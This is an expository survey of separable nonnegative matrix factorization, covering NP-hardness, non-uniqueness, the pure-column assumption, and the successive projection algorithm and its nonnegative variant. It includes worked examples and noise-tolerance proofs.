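# Separable nonnegative matrix factorization: algorithms, noise guarantees and the search for pure examples

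## Nonnegative factorization and the separability assumption

Nonnegative matrix factorization (NMF) represents many data points as mixtures of a few common ingredients, which can be added but not subtracted. The data form an m-by-n matrix X whose columns are the data points. NMF factors X, exactly or approximately, into a product WH of two smaller matrices with no negative entries, W (m by r) and H (r by n). The r columns of W, called basis vectors, are the ingredients, and each column of H lists the weights that combine them into one data point. Paatero and Tapper introduced the method in 1994, and it became popular after Lee and Seung used it in 1999 to break images of faces into eyes, noses and lips.

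*The Why and How of Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (Gillis, 2014) illustrates the factorization with aerial imaging. A hyperspectral camera records, for every pixel, the fraction of light that the ground reflects at 100 to 200 wavelengths. If, at three of these wavelengths, grass reflects (0.10, 0.05, 0.50) and road surface reflects (0.15, 0.15, 0.20), then a pixel that covers 30% grass and 70% road has the spectrum 0.3 × (0.10, 0.05, 0.50) + 0.7 × (0.15, 0.15, 0.20) = (0.135, 0.12, 0.29). The analyst has to recover both the pure spectra (the columns of W) and the proportions (the columns of H) from the pixels alone. Negative weights would have no physical meaning, because a pixel cannot contain a negative proportion of grass. The same arithmetic applies to text, where a column of X holds the word counts of a document, a basis vector is a topic, and the weights give the share of each topic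 in the document.

### Hardness

Without the sign constraint, the problem is easy because the truncated singular value decomposition (SVD) gives the best approximation of any chosen rank. With the constraint, Vavasis (2007) proved in *On the complexity of nonnegative matrix factorization* that the exact version is NP-hard. In this version, X has rank r, and the task is to decide whether X = WH for some nonnegative W and H with inner dimension r. Unless P = NP, no algorithm solves every instance in time polynomial in m, n and r.

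The proof first scales every data column so that its entries sum to one. The columns are then points in a polytope, the set of nonnegative vectors in the span of the data whose entries sum to one. An exact factorization amounts to a simplex with r corners (a triangle for r = 3, a tetrahedron for r = 4) that contains all the points and stays inside the polytope. For r = 2 such a simplex always exists, because the polytope is an interval, which is itself a simplex. Vavasis's building block, for r = 3, is the unit square with four points in it: (0, ½), (1, ½), (½, ¼) and (½, ¾). Exactly two triangles contain the points and stay inside the square, one with corners (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, ½), the other its mirror image. They can represent the two values of a true-or-false variable. By linking many such squares in a higher dimension, Vavasis encoded 3-SAT, the standard hard problem of finding truth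 values that satisfy a list of three-term clauses.

Vavasis left open whether the problem is NP-complete, though later papers often report this result as NP-completeness, including Arora, Ge and colleagues (2011) in the abstract of *Computing a Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*. *A universality theorem for nonnegative matrix factorizations* (2016) showed that the problem is exactly as hard as deciding whether an arbitrary system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution.

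Most applications need only a few ingredients, and a small r makes exact factorization tractable in theory. Arora and colleagues gave an algorithm whose running time is polynomial in m and n for every fixed r, and Moitra later reduced the exponent to the order of r². For an urban scene with six materials, the exponent is still of the order of 36, and Gillis rules the approach out for real data. When the data fit only approximately, the problem is hard even for r = 2. Vandaele (2026), in *Strong NP-Hardness of Rank-2 Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, proved that finding the best least-squares approximation with two basis vectors is NP-hard. Colbrook had posted an AI-generated proof of NP-hardness shortly before, in September 2026. The easy cases at r = 2 are those in which the truncated SVD has no negative entries.

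In practice, people use heuristics that alternate between improving W with H fixed and improving H with W fixed. Each half-step is a convex problem, but the whole procedure is at best guaranteed to reach a stationary point, where no small change helps. These heuristics often work well, but when they return a poor fit, the user cannot tell whether the data have no good factorization or the heuristic failed to find one.

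### More than one answer

A matrix can also have many exact factorizations, a difficulty that unlimited computing power would not remove. Some differ only trivially, such as when the basis vectors are reordered, or one is doubled and its weights halved. But any invertible matrix Q for which WQ and Q⁻¹H are both nonnegative gives another exact factorization, and its basis vectors may represent different topics or materials.

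Donoho and Stodden, in *When Does Non-Negative Matrix Factorization Give a Correct Decomposition into Parts?*, showed how easily a nonnegative factorization can fail to be unique. If every entry of X is positive and r equals m, the data lie strictly inside the nonnegative orthant, the region where all coordinates are at least zero. The m unit vectors generate the whole orthant, so they can express all the data. Tilting each unit vector slightly toward the all-ones vector gives a narrower cone that still contains every data point. Infinitely many such tilts work, and nothing in the data favors one over another.

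In *A Characterization of the Non-Uniqueness of Nonnegative Matrix Factorizations*, Pan and Doshi-Velez (2016) classify all the ways a nonnegative factorization can be non-unique. The alternative sets of basis vectors may span the same r-dimensional subspace or different subspaces, or the data may allow both kinds of alternative. Alternatives in different subspaces can arise only when X has rank lower than r. Practitioners commonly look for alternatives by restarting their heuristic from random positions and comparing the results. This can reveal non-uniqueness but cannot rule it out.

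### Separability

The separability assumption addresses both difficulties. X is separable if every basis vector has at least one pure column, meaning a data column that contains only that basis vector, up to scale. In the aerial image, this means that some pixel shows only grass and another shows only road.

Separability can be stated in three equivalent ways. First, the basis vectors (the columns of W) are a subset of the columns of X, up to scaling. Second, some r columns of the weight matrix H form an identity matrix after reordering and rescaling. *Sparse Separable Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2020) writes this as X = W[I_r, H′]Π, where I_r is the identity, H′ holds the weights of the remaining columns and Π permutes the columns into their order in X. Third, the conic hull of the data (all nonnegative combinations of the columns of X) has exactly r extreme rays, each containing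 a data column.

The forms are equivalent provided that no basis vector lies in the conic hull of the others. A column of H with a single nonzero entry describes a data point made of one basis vector, so an identity matrix inside H means that X has a pure column for each basis vector. Every other data column is a nonnegative combination of the pure ones, so the conic hull of X is the conic hull of the pure columns, and its extreme rays run through them. For the converse, Kumar, Sindhwani and Kambadur (2012), in *Fast Conical Hull Algorithms for Near-separable Non-negative Matrix Factorization*, rely on the standard theorem that a cone generated by finitely many nonnegative vectors has a unique set of extreme rays, and that some of those vectors lie on them. If there are r rays, picking one data column from each gives W. Pan, Leplat and colleagues (2025), in *A Provably-Correct and Robust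 Convex Model for Smooth Separable NMF*, observe that if a basis vector did lie in the conic hull of the others, nothing could distinguish it from a mixed data point, and that one can drop it and work with a smaller r.

Separability reduces the search for W from a continuum of possible matrices to a choice of r of the data matrix's n columns. The right choice is unique, apart from duplicate columns on the same ray, because the extreme rays are unique. Once W is known, H can be found by nonnegative least squares, which is a convex problem. H is also unique if W has full rank. Arora and colleagues point out that if W does not have full rank, some document is both a mixture of one set of topics and a mixture of a disjoint set, which makes the topics a poor basis for describing documents.

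The assumption's requirements depend on the data and the orientation of the matrix. For sound recordings, each source must be the only active one at some moment. For text with documents as columns, separability of X requires each topic to have a document that discusses nothing else. Separability of the transpose Xᵀ instead requires each topic to have an "anchor word", a word that occurs in no other topic. A collection can easily have an anchor word for every topic without having a single-topic document for every topic.

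### From cone to convex hull

Many algorithms work with convex hulls, in which the weights sum to one, so they need a way to get there from cones. Gillis and Vavasis (2012), in *Fast and Robust Recursive Algorithms for Separable Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, divide every nonzero column of X by the sum of its entries. If D_A denotes the diagonal matrix of the column sums of A, then

X D_X⁻¹ = (W D_W⁻¹)(D_W H D_X⁻¹).

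The columns on the left and the rescaled basis vectors all sum to one, so every column of the new weight matrix must also sum to one. Geometrically, the rescaling intersects the cone with the flat surface on which entries sum to one. The cone's extreme rays become corners, so finding the pure columns means finding the corners of a cloud of points.

Normalization changes the weights, and one has to undo this before reading them as proportions. The entries of the grass spectrum above sum to 0.65, those of the road spectrum to 0.50 and those of the mixed pixel to 0.545. The grass weight of the normalized pixel is therefore 0.3 × 0.65 / 0.545, or about 0.36, instead of 0.30. Dividing a faint column by its small sum also magnifies the errors in it. Kumar and colleagues add that in text analysis, normalization interferes with the usual weighting of words by how informative they are, which hurts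 performance.

A milder condition requires only that the weights in each column sum to at most one. The data then lie in the convex hull of the basis vectors and the origin. Gillis and Vavasis prefer this version for images because it covers dark background pixels, whose spectrum is zero, and pixels in shadow. If the 30/70 pixel receives half the light, its weights are 0.15 and 0.35. They sum to 0.5, which satisfies the milder condition but not the strict one.

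This geometry requires nonnegative weights but not a nonnegative W. Dividing by the column sum, however, is safe only for nonnegative data. When entries may have either sign, the sum can be zero or negative, so a condition on the weights that was previously a convenience becomes an assumption about the data.

### Origins of the assumption

The idea first appeared in remote sensing, as the pure-pixel assumption. Barbarino, Gillis and Saha (2025), in *Robustness of Minimum-Volume Nonnegative Matrix Factorization under an Expanded Sufficiently Scattered Condition*, credit the word "separability" to Donoho and Stodden's 2003 paper, which studied uniqueness and offered no new algorithm. Donoho and Stodden considered images that combine several parts, each in one of several positions. Their separability condition requires every part-and-position pair to have a marker pixel that is nonzero only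 for that pair. If the images are the columns of X, a marker pixel is a row, so this is a condition on Xᵀ, like the anchor-word condition. They also required the collection to contain every combination of positions. They proved that, under both conditions, only one set of basis vectors within the span of the true parts fits the data.

Their test case was a set of 256 drawings of a stick figure with four limbs, each in one of four positions. Lee and Seung's heuristic recovered the 16 limb images, but several of them contained traces of the torso, because the torso appears in the same place in every drawing.

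Kumar and colleagues later wrote that Donoho and Stodden had derived uniqueness from separability, but this description omits the theorem's requirement on combinations. Pan and Doshi-Velez found that the original theorem must also require each part to have at least three positions, and gave a counterexample with two parts in two positions each. The four possible images are (1,0,1,0), (0,1,1,0), (1,0,0,1) and (0,1,0,1). The four unit vectors generate these images, as intended, but the images also serve as their own basis.

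Arora and colleagues then applied the assumption, previously used to prove uniqueness, to computing the factorization. They dropped the requirement on combinations, kept only separability, and gave the first polynomial-time algorithm for data that satisfy it.

### A perfect fit with impure columns

An error of zero from such an algorithm does not prove that the chosen columns are pure. Take three data columns, (2, 1), (1, 2) and (1.5, 1.5). The third is half the first plus half the second, so the first two columns form an exact separable basis with r = 2. The unit vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) also fit the data exactly, and if they are the true ingredients, then every data column is a mixture. The first column, for example, is two parts (1, 0) to one part (0, 1). Both factorizations have zero error, so no measure of fit can distinguish them.

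When r = 2, separability does not in general show that the data contain pure examples, because every nonnegative matrix of rank 2 is separable, whatever process produced it. The columns of such a matrix generate a cone in a plane, which has at most two edges. The same problem can arise at higher r. Gillis gives the columns (0,1,1), (1,0,1), (1,1,0) and (1,1,1). The last is half the sum of the other three, so those three form a perfect separable basis, even though each is an equal mixture of two unit vectors.

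A separable factorization always returns the tightest cone around the data. The true basis vectors may span a wider one, and Barbarino and colleagues note that one can typically enlarge the hull in infinitely many ways without leaving the nonnegative orthant. So the uniqueness claimed in papers on separable NMF holds among factorizations that take the columns of W from the data. It extends to all nonnegative factorizations of the same size if H has pure columns and W has marker rows, a condition that Wang and Yuan (2026) call two-sided separability in *Identifiability of Nonnegative Tensor Decompositions via Positive Scattering*. Otherwise, evidence that the selected columns are pure has to come from outside the matrix, for example from a spectrum of grass measured on the ground.

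The test can still show that data are not separable. When r is at least 3, a data cone can have more than r extreme rays, and if it does, no choice of r columns reproduces the data exactly. Vavasis's four points, for example, are the corners of a rhombus, so their cone has four extreme rays, yet an exact factorization with r = 3 exists. Each of the two triangles that solve the problem has only one corner on a data point. The example also shows why Arora and colleagues warn against taking the number of extreme rays as the smallest possible number of ingredients.

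Counting rays works as a test only for exact data. Kumar and colleagues remark that in noisy, high-dimensional data, almost every point can look extreme. A practical test must therefore check whether r columns reproduce the others to within the noise, which requires a way to measure noise.

### Noise and conditioning

The usual model adds an error matrix N to a separable matrix WH, giving X = WH + N. Such data are called near-separable. The noise level ε is the largest norm of any column of N, where the norm is Euclidean unless stated otherwise, so one corrupted pixel in a million can determine ε.

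Noise of size ε = 0.01 may be negligible or may ruin the factorization, depending on W. Barbarino and Gillis (2024), in *On the Robustness of the Successive Projection Algorithm*, compare ε with two numbers. The first, K(W), is the largest norm of any basis vector and sets the scale. The second is the smallest singular value σ_r(W), which is the minimum length of Wh over unit vectors h. A change h in the weights therefore moves a data point by at least σ_r(W)‖h‖, so noise of size ε can hide changes in the weights of up to about ε/σ_r(W). When the basis vectors are nearly linearly dependent, σ_r(W) is close to zero and very different mixtures can look almost alike. The conditioning ratio 𝒦(W) = K(W)/σ_r(W) is at most the condition number of W and at least that number divided by √r.

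For r = 3, the basis vectors are the corners of a triangle. If they are the unit vectors (1,0,0), (0,1,0) and (0,0,1), the triangle is equilateral, the vectors are orthogonal, and K(W), σ₃(W) and 𝒦(W) all equal 1. Moving the third corner to (0.495, 0.495, 0.01), almost onto the line between the other two, makes the triangle very thin and raises 𝒦(W) to about 120. Noise of size 0.01 in that column can then push it into the conic hull of the other two, so that the third ingredient is no longer distinguishable in the data.

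A well-shaped triangle can also be badly conditioned if its plane passes very close to the origin. Barbarino and Gillis take the corners (−1, −1, δ), (1, 0, δ) and (0, 1, δ) with a small δ. These three vectors are nearly dependent, so 𝒦(W) grows like 1/δ and is about 80 at δ = 0.01.

Some methods do not require W to have full rank, and for them σ_r(W) is too strict a measure. Pan and colleagues instead use κ(W), the smallest distance from any basis vector to the conic hull of the others, measured as the sum of absolute differences between entries. The four images in Pan and Doshi-Velez's counterexample show how much the two measures can differ. The first and fourth images add up to the same vector as the second and third, so σ₄(W) is zero when the images are the basis. But each image is far from the cone of the other three, and κ(W) is 2, the largest value possible for columns with these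 entries.

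## The successive projection algorithm

When the weights in each data column sum to at most one, no mixture can be longer than the longest basis vector. The successive projection algorithm (SPA), which Barbarino and colleagues call the most widely used greedy method for separable data, finds pure columns by applying this fact repeatedly. Given X and the number r of basis vectors, it starts with a residual matrix R equal to X and proceeds as follows:

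1. Select the column u of R with the largest Euclidean norm and record its position.
2. Project every column of R onto the orthogonal complement of u, which means replacing each column x by x − (uᵀx / uᵀu)u.
3. Repeat steps 1 and 2 until r positions are on record.

The columns of the original X at the recorded positions form W.

This example uses the basis vectors (3, 0, 0), (1, 2, 0) and (1, 1, 2), and two mixtures. The first mixture, (2, 1, 0), is half the first basis vector and half the second. The other, (5/3, 1, 2/3), is an equal mixture of all three. The table gives the norm of each column in R at the start of each round, with the selected column in bold.

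| Column of X | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0, 0) | **3** | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 2, 0) | 2.24 | 2 | **1.79** |
| (1, 1, 2) | 2.45 | **2.24** | 0 |
| (2, 1, 0) | 2.24 | 1 | 0.89 |
| (5/3, 1, 2/3) | 2.05 | 1.20 | 0.60 |

SPA first selects (3, 0, 0). Projecting out this direction sets the first coordinate of every column to zero, so the other two basis vectors become (0, 2, 0) and (0, 1, 2). SPA selects the second, which is longer. Projecting out its direction turns (0, 2, 0) into (0, 1.6, −0.8), which is the longest column in round 3. Projecting out that column makes R zero. SPA has selected the first, third and second basis vectors, in that order, and neither mixture.

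Taking the three longest columns of X would not have been enough, because the second basis vector and the mixture (2, 1, 0) both initially have norm √5. The projection separates them by removing the half of the mixture that came from (3, 0, 0), leaving only half of (0, 2, 0).

### Why it works on exact data

The proof by Gillis and Vavasis assumes that X = WH is separable and free of noise, that W has rank r, and that the weights in each column of H sum to at most one. Each data column is then a weighted average of the basis vectors and the origin:

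Wh = h₁w₁ + … + h_r w_r + (1 − h₁ − … − h_r)·0.

Let f(x) = ‖x‖². This function is strictly convex, meaning that its value at a weighted average of different points is smaller than the average of its values at those points. Since f(0) = 0,

f(Wh) ≤ h₁f(w₁) + … + h_r f(w_r) ≤ max f(w_k).

The first inequality is strict unless all the weight lies on a single point. A data column can therefore reach the maximum only if it is pure. Geometrically, the data lie in a polytope, and a strictly convex function on a polytope reaches its maximum only at corners.

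The same argument applies after a projection. If P is the projection matrix, the new residual is PX = (PW)H, with the same weights H. The selected basis vector becomes zero, so its weight is added to that of the origin. The other r − 1 projected basis vectors are still linearly independent. If some nontrivial combination of them were zero, the same combination of the original vectors would be a multiple of the selected one, and W would not have rank r. The next round is therefore the same problem with one fewer basis vector, and by induction SPA finds all r.

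Ties are harmless here because only pure columns can tie for the maximum. Duplicates of a pure column are also harmless, because when SPA projects out that column, its copies become zero.

However, SPA requires the limit on the weights. If the mixture (2, 1, 0) appeared in the data at twice its size, as (4, 2, 0), its norm would be 4.47 and SPA would select it first. Data that do not naturally satisfy the limit therefore need normalizing before running SPA.

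The proof allows entries of either sign in W. The induction would fail if it required W to be nonnegative, because projection usually creates negative entries, such as the −0.8 in the example. SPA therefore also works on data with negative entries, provided that the weights already sum to at most one.

### Other ways to measure length

Gillis and Vavasis proved their results for a whole family of algorithms, in which another function f replaces the squared norm in step 1 while step 2 stays the same. They require f to have its minimum at the origin, with f(0) = 0, and to satisfy two further conditions. It must be strongly convex, which means that for some μ > 0 and every δ between 0 and 1,

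f(δx + (1 − δ)y) ≤ δf(x) + (1 − δ)f(y) − (μ/2)δ(1 − δ)‖x − y‖².

The gradient of f must also be Lipschitz continuous, meaning that for some constant L, the gradients at x and y differ by at most L‖x − y‖. Convexity is enough when the data are exact, but the Lipschitz condition matters when there is noise because it limits how much a small error can change the value of f.

The sum of absolute values is convex but not strictly convex, and it can fail even on exact data. With the columns (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5), all three sums equal 1, so the algorithm may select the mixture (0.5, 0.5). The largest absolute entry can fail in the same way on (1, 0), (1, 1) and (1, 0.5).

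The squared norm has μ = L = 2. Up to scaling, it is the only admissible function for which the two constants are equal, and equality gives the best error bounds in Gillis and Vavasis's analysis. Those are worst-case bounds, and another function can do better on particular data. For example, summing x_i²/(1 + |x_i|) over the entries of a column reduces the influence of very large entries. In a small example from Gillis and Vavasis, this function recovers both basis vectors for noise parameter values up to 1.15, compared with 0.69 for the squared norm.

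### Cost

Carrying out the steps above literally takes about 6mnr arithmetic operations. When the data are sparse, as word counts are, subtracting multiples of a dense column from every other column also fills R with nonzero entries, so R may no longer fit in memory.

An implementation can avoid forming R altogether, because step 1 needs only the norms of its columns. If u has unit length, Pythagoras's theorem gives

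‖(I − uuᵀ)x‖² = ‖x‖² − (uᵀx)².

So the algorithm only needs to store one squared norm per column and subtract (uᵀx)² from it in each round. In the example, the residual of the mixture (5/3, 1, 2/3) has squared norm 13/9 at the start of round 2. That round selects the direction u = (0, 1, 2)/√5, which gives (uᵀx)² = 49/45. The difference is 16/45, whose square root is the 0.60 in the table. Since u is orthogonal to all the directions removed earlier, uᵀx is the same whether x comes from the residual or from the original data. Each round therefore multiplies the original matrix by one vector, and Barbarino and Gillis give the total number of operations as on the order of r times the number of nonzero entries in X.

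For dense data, the shortcut reduces the count to about 2mnr operations, plus a term of order mr². On a hyperspectral image with 188 wavelengths and 47,750 pixels, Gillis and Vavasis found it about 20 times faster than the literal version, and it extracted 15 columns in less than half a second on a laptop. Extracting r = 20 columns from a 19,949 by 43,586 text matrix took about half a second. The subtraction loses accuracy when x is almost parallel to u, but the algorithm would not select such a column because its remaining norm is tiny. The two versions selected the same columns in all of Gillis and Vavasis's tests, which included 40,000 random matrices.

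SPA's only parameter to tune is r, which need not be fixed in advance. The early selections do not depend on r, so a user can stop once the residual norms fall below a threshold, or select more columns later without starting again.

### Earlier versions of the algorithm

The selection rule is much older than its use for separable data. *Linear Least Squares Solutions by Householder Transformations* (Businger and Golub, 1965) gave a program that factors a matrix into an orthogonal and a triangular part, at each step choosing the column with the largest remaining sum of squares. This method, QR factorization with column pivoting, selects the same columns as SPA. The program also uses the shortcut above, updating the sums of squares by subtraction.

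The name comes from chemistry, where Araujo et al. (2001), in *The successive projections algorithm for variable selection in spectroscopic multicomponent analysis*, wanted to predict the concentrations of five metals in a solution from its absorption spectrum. Neighboring wavelengths carry nearly the same information, which makes regression unstable, so they looked for a subset of wavelengths with little overlap. The columns of their matrix were wavelengths, and they were not looking for pure samples. With a fifth of the wavelengths, they got a prediction error of 0.02 mg/l. A genetic algorithm gave errors between 0.01 and 0.03 mg/l depending on the run, and took 200 times longer.

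Galvão, Araújo and colleagues describe their full procedure in *Cross-validation for the selection of spectral variables using the successive projections algorithm*. It builds a sequence of selections from each possible starting column, compares the resulting subsets by how well they predict, and then discards variables that contribute little. SPA for separable data keeps only the sequence that starts from the longest column.

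Remote sensing researchers developed the same method independently. Gillis and Vavasis identify it with Ren and Chang's automatic target generation process and, apart from a preliminary dimension reduction, with the successive volume maximization algorithm of Chan and colleagues. The second name refers to the volume of the parallelepiped spanned by the selected columns. In the example, this volume is the product of the norms of the selected residuals, 3 × √5 × √3.2 = 12. SPA greedily makes the volume large by taking the longest residual at each step, so it returns widely spread columns even when the data are far from separable. *Revisiting column subset selection through the lens of submodularity* (2026) studies the same rule as a way to choose representative columns of any matrix.

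Statisticians now use SPA as one step in larger procedures. *Mixed Membership sub-Gaussian Models* (2026) studies data in which each point belongs partly to several groups. Its algorithm first computes r leading eigenvectors, which give r numbers per data point, and then runs SPA on these numbers. For n data points, the SPA step takes on the order of nr² operations, which is negligible when r is much smaller than n.

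### The rank limit

Each round of SPA lowers the rank of the residual by one, so on exact data the residual is zero after rank(W) rounds. SPA therefore cannot find more than rank(W) basis vectors, however clearly separated they are, and rank(W) is at most m, the number of rows of X.

The four images in Pan and Doshi-Velez's counterexample, (1, 0, 1, 0), (0, 1, 1, 0), (1, 0, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 0, 1), show how this happens. The matrix of these images has only rank 3. All four have norm √2, so SPA may start with the first. The fourth is orthogonal to the first and keeps its full length, so SPA selects it next. The second and third images now have the residuals (−½, ½, ½, −½) and (½, −½, −½, ½), which point in opposite directions. Selecting either one reduces the other to zero, so SPA misses that image.

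A translation in the first round can gain at most one extra column. *Successive Nonnegative Projection Algorithm for Robust Nonnegative Blind Source Separation* (Gillis, 2013) goes further by changing the projection. The successive nonnegative projection algorithm (SNPA) still selects the column with the longest residual. It then approximates each original data column by the closest combination of the selected columns with nonnegative weights that sum to at most one. The new residual is the difference between the data column and this approximation. SNPA therefore projects onto the convex hull of the selected columns and the origin, while SPA projects onto the whole subspace the selected columns span.

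On the four images, SNPA can make the same first three selections as SPA. The remaining image equals the first plus the fourth minus the second. SPA's projection allows the weight of −1, so it leaves no residual. SNPA does not allow negative weights, and its best approximation of the remaining image is half the first plus half the fourth. This leaves a residual of length 1, so SNPA selects the remaining image in a fourth round.

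The earlier proof needs one change, because a projection with constraints is not linear and does not leave H unchanged. If SNPA approximates each basis vector separately, averaging these approximations with the weights h gives a permissible approximation of the mixture Wh. The best approximation of Wh is at least as good, so its residual is at most as long as the same weighted average of the basis vectors' residuals. By convexity, the largest residual again occurs at a pure column. W need not have full rank; it is enough that the residuals of the basis vectors not yet selected are nonzero and distinct.

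That condition can fail. Gillis gives an example with basis vectors (4, 0), (1, 1) and (3, 1). SNPA selects (4, 0) first, after which the other two both have the residual (0, 1), as does every mixture on the segment between them. If the data are exact, Gillis's rule for ties correctly selects (3, 1), because it prefers the longer original column. But the slightest noise breaks the tie, and SNPA may then select a mixture such as (2, 1). Some slower methods based on linear programming can handle this case.

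SNPA also takes much longer than SPA. The number of operations still grows in proportion to mnr, but each round requires solving n small constrained least-squares problems, whereas SPA needs a single matrix-vector product. Gillis compared the two on random data with 240 columns and 20 basis vectors in 10 dimensions. SPA took less than 0.01 seconds and necessarily stopped at 10 columns. SNPA took 7.67 seconds on average and recovered all 20 when the standard deviation of the noise was at most 0.017.

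When W is well conditioned, SPA and SNPA usually select the same columns, so SNPA's extra running time brings little benefit. SNPA can still help when W has full rank but is badly conditioned. In simulations with 20 basis vectors in 20 dimensions and an average condition number of about 5,000, SPA recovered every basis vector only up to a noise level of 0.0001, and SNPA up to 0.0031. Gillis also ran both on a 94,249-pixel aerial image of an urban area, extracting eight columns. SPA took under half a second and SNPA about a minute. Six of the eight columns were the same, but only SNPA separated grass from trees, and its columns reproduced the image with a relative error of 5.64%, compared with 9.45% for SPA.

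## How much noise successive projection tolerates

Noise can make a mixture longer than every pure column, so that SPA selects the mixture. It can also tilt the direction that SPA projects out, which leaves part of an already selected basis vector in the residual. Gillis and Vavasis proved that both effects remain small when the noise is small, and their theorem gives explicit constants.

The theorem applies to near-separable data in which W has rank r ≥ 2 and the weights in each column of H sum to at most one. For the Euclidean norm, it requires the noise level to satisfy

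ε < σ_r(W) · min(1/(2√(r−1)), 1/4) / (1 + 80𝒦(W)²).

Under this condition, the r columns that SPA selects match the basis vectors one to one, and each lies within

ε̄ = ε(1 + 80𝒦(W)²)

of its partner. Together, the two formulas imply that ε̄ is less than σ_r(W)/4. Any two basis vectors are at least √2·σ_r(W) apart, so there is never any doubt about which basis vector a selected column represents.

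Suppose r = 5 and the basis vectors are orthonormal, so that K(W), σ₅(W) and 𝒦(W) all equal 1. The limit on ε is then (1/4)/81, or about 0.31% of the length of a basis vector, and the error is at most 81 times the noise. If K(W) is still 1 but σ₅(W) is 0.1, then 𝒦(W) is 10 and the limit falls to 0.1 × 0.25/8001, or about 0.0003%. Lowering σ_r(W) by a factor of 10 lowers the limit by a factor of almost 1,000, because the limit is proportional to σ_r(W)³/K(W)² for large 𝒦(W). The number of basis vectors matters much less. With 50 orthonormal vectors instead of 5, the limit is still about 0.09%.

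### Guarantee and practice

These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and in experiments SPA tolerates far more noise than they allow. Gillis and Vavasis tested it on random matrices with 20 basis vectors in 200 dimensions, for which K(W) averaged 8.64 and σ₂₀(W) averaged 2.95. With these averages, the theorem's limit on ε is about 0.0005. In one test, the data consisted of the basis vectors and the midpoints of all 190 pairs, and the noise pushed each midpoint away from the average of the basis vectors. SPA still found all 20 pure columns when the longest noise column had length 0.77, about 1,600 times the limit. In another test, with random mixtures and Gaussian noise, SPA found all 20 until the longest noise column reached a length of about 3.8.

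The gap is even larger for badly conditioned data. Barbarino and Gillis generated matrices with 10 basis vectors and a condition number of one million. The theorem's limit for such data is around 10⁻²⁰, far below the rounding error of double-precision arithmetic, so the theorem guarantees nothing on a real computer. SPA still recovered every pure column when the total norm of the noise was at most 0.000005 times that of the exact data. On well-conditioned matrices of the same size, it tolerated a ratio of 0.136.

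No guarantee against arbitrary noise can extend beyond σ_r(W), as *Semidefinite Programming Based Preconditioning for More Robust Near-Separable Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (Gillis and Vavasis, 2013) shows with a simple example. If W is σ times the identity matrix, noise equal to −σ times the identity turns all the pure columns into zeros. Random noise is very unlikely to do this, and in the Gaussian test above, SPA succeeded with noise columns longer than σ₂₀(W).

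### The proof for one selection

On exact data, a mixture cannot be as long as the longest basis vector. In their proof, Gillis and Vavasis measure how much shorter it must be and compare this deficit with the changes in length that noise can cause. For the squared norm, the strong convexity inequality holds with equality, so a mixture with weight δ on vector a and 1 − δ on vector b has a squared norm δ(1 − δ)‖a − b‖² below the weighted average of ‖a‖² and ‖b‖². This gap is largest for even mixtures of vectors that are far apart.

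To cover all mixtures, let ω be the smaller of the shortest basis vector's length and 1/√2 times the smallest distance between two basis vectors. If δ ≤ ½ and no weight in a mixture exceeds 1 − δ, the mixture's squared norm is below that of the longest basis vector by at least δ(1 − δ)ω², which is at least δω²/2.

Let K = K(W). Noise of length ε increases the squared norm of the mixture by at most 2Kε + ε², and this increase is at most 3Kε because ε is smaller than K. Noise reduces the squared norm of the longest pure column by at most 2Kε, so it can make up a total deficit of at most 5Kε. If δ = 10Kε/ω², a mixture whose weights are all below 1 − δ has a deficit at least that large, so SPA cannot select it. The column SPA selects therefore has weight at least 1 − δ on a single basis vector. The argument requires δ ≤ ½, which means ε ≤ ω²/(20K).

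It remains to convert this weight into a distance. The rest of the column's weight, at most δ, belongs to other basis vectors or to the origin, all of which lie within 2K of the dominant basis vector. It therefore displaces the column by at most 2Kδ = 20(K/ω)²ε. Adding the column's own noise gives a total error of at most

ε(1 + 20K²/ω²).

If the basis vectors are orthonormal and the noise is 0.001, the selected column has a weight of at least 0.99 on one basis vector and lies within 0.021 of that vector.

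The square in the theorem comes from this last conversion, which multiplies the misplaced weight, of order Kε/ω², by a distance of up to 2K. The product is of order (K/ω)²ε.

A selection rule without curvature has no such margin. Vertex component analysis, a widely used method in remote sensing, also alternates between selecting a column and projecting, but it selects the column that maximizes a random linear function. Any corner of the data cloud can maximize a linear function, so a mixture can be selected as soon as noise pushes it slightly outside the convex hull of the basis vectors. At every positive noise level in the test with outward-moving midpoints, the method missed at least one pure column.

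### Errors left over from earlier selections

On exact data, projecting out a selected column removes one basis vector completely. With noise, SPA projects out a column x that is only close to a basis vector w. Because the projection sends x to zero, what remains of w equals the projection of w − x, so it is at most as long as the selection error w − x. Later projections cannot lengthen this remainder or the noise.

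Projections also shorten the basis vectors that SPA has yet to find and may bring them closer together, which would reduce ω. The singular values of W limit this effect. Projecting out k directions reduces the rank of W by at most k, and by a standard interlacing theorem, the (r−k)th singular value of the projected matrix is still at least σ_r(W). This matrix includes the k leftovers, each at most ε̄ long, so setting them aside lowers that singular value by at most √k·ε̄.

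The factor 1/(2√(r−1)) in the theorem's noise limit keeps this loss below σ_r(W)/2, so the smallest singular value of the remaining basis vectors never falls below σ_r(W)/2. Since ω is at least this singular value, (K/ω)² is at most 4𝒦(W)², which turns the 20 in the single-step bound into 80. The factor 1/4 in the noise limit ensures that every leftover is less than half as long as any basis vector SPA has yet to find, so SPA does not select a leftover.

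The errors do not accumulate from round to round. Projection changes the basis vectors but not the weights, so a column with weight 1 − δ on one basis vector in the residual has the same weight in the original data. Its error in the original data therefore stays within the same bound, ε(1 + 80𝒦(W)²), in every round.

### Smaller errors at the first step and for two basis vectors

Barbarino and Gillis removed the square from the bound for the first selection. If ε is at most σ_r(W)/(8𝒦(W)), the first selected column lies within 33𝒦(W)ε of a basis vector. In the example with K(W) = 1 and σ_r(W) = 0.1, this allows noise of up to 0.125% and lowers the error bound from 8,001ε to 330ε.

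The improvement comes from tracking distances more carefully. The older proof uses the smallest distance between basis vectors to bound the deficit, and the largest possible distance to bound the displacement. But for a mixture of two particular basis vectors, both quantities depend on the same distance d. Noise can shift a weight of at most 8Kε/d² from one vector to the other, which moves the column by at most d times as much, or 8Kε/d. Noise can shift more weight between vectors that are close together, but each unit of weight then moves the column less. Since d is at least √2·σ_r(W), the error is of order 𝒦(W)ε. Barbarino and Gillis extend this to mixtures of many basis vectors by showing that the worst cases lie on the edges between two of them.

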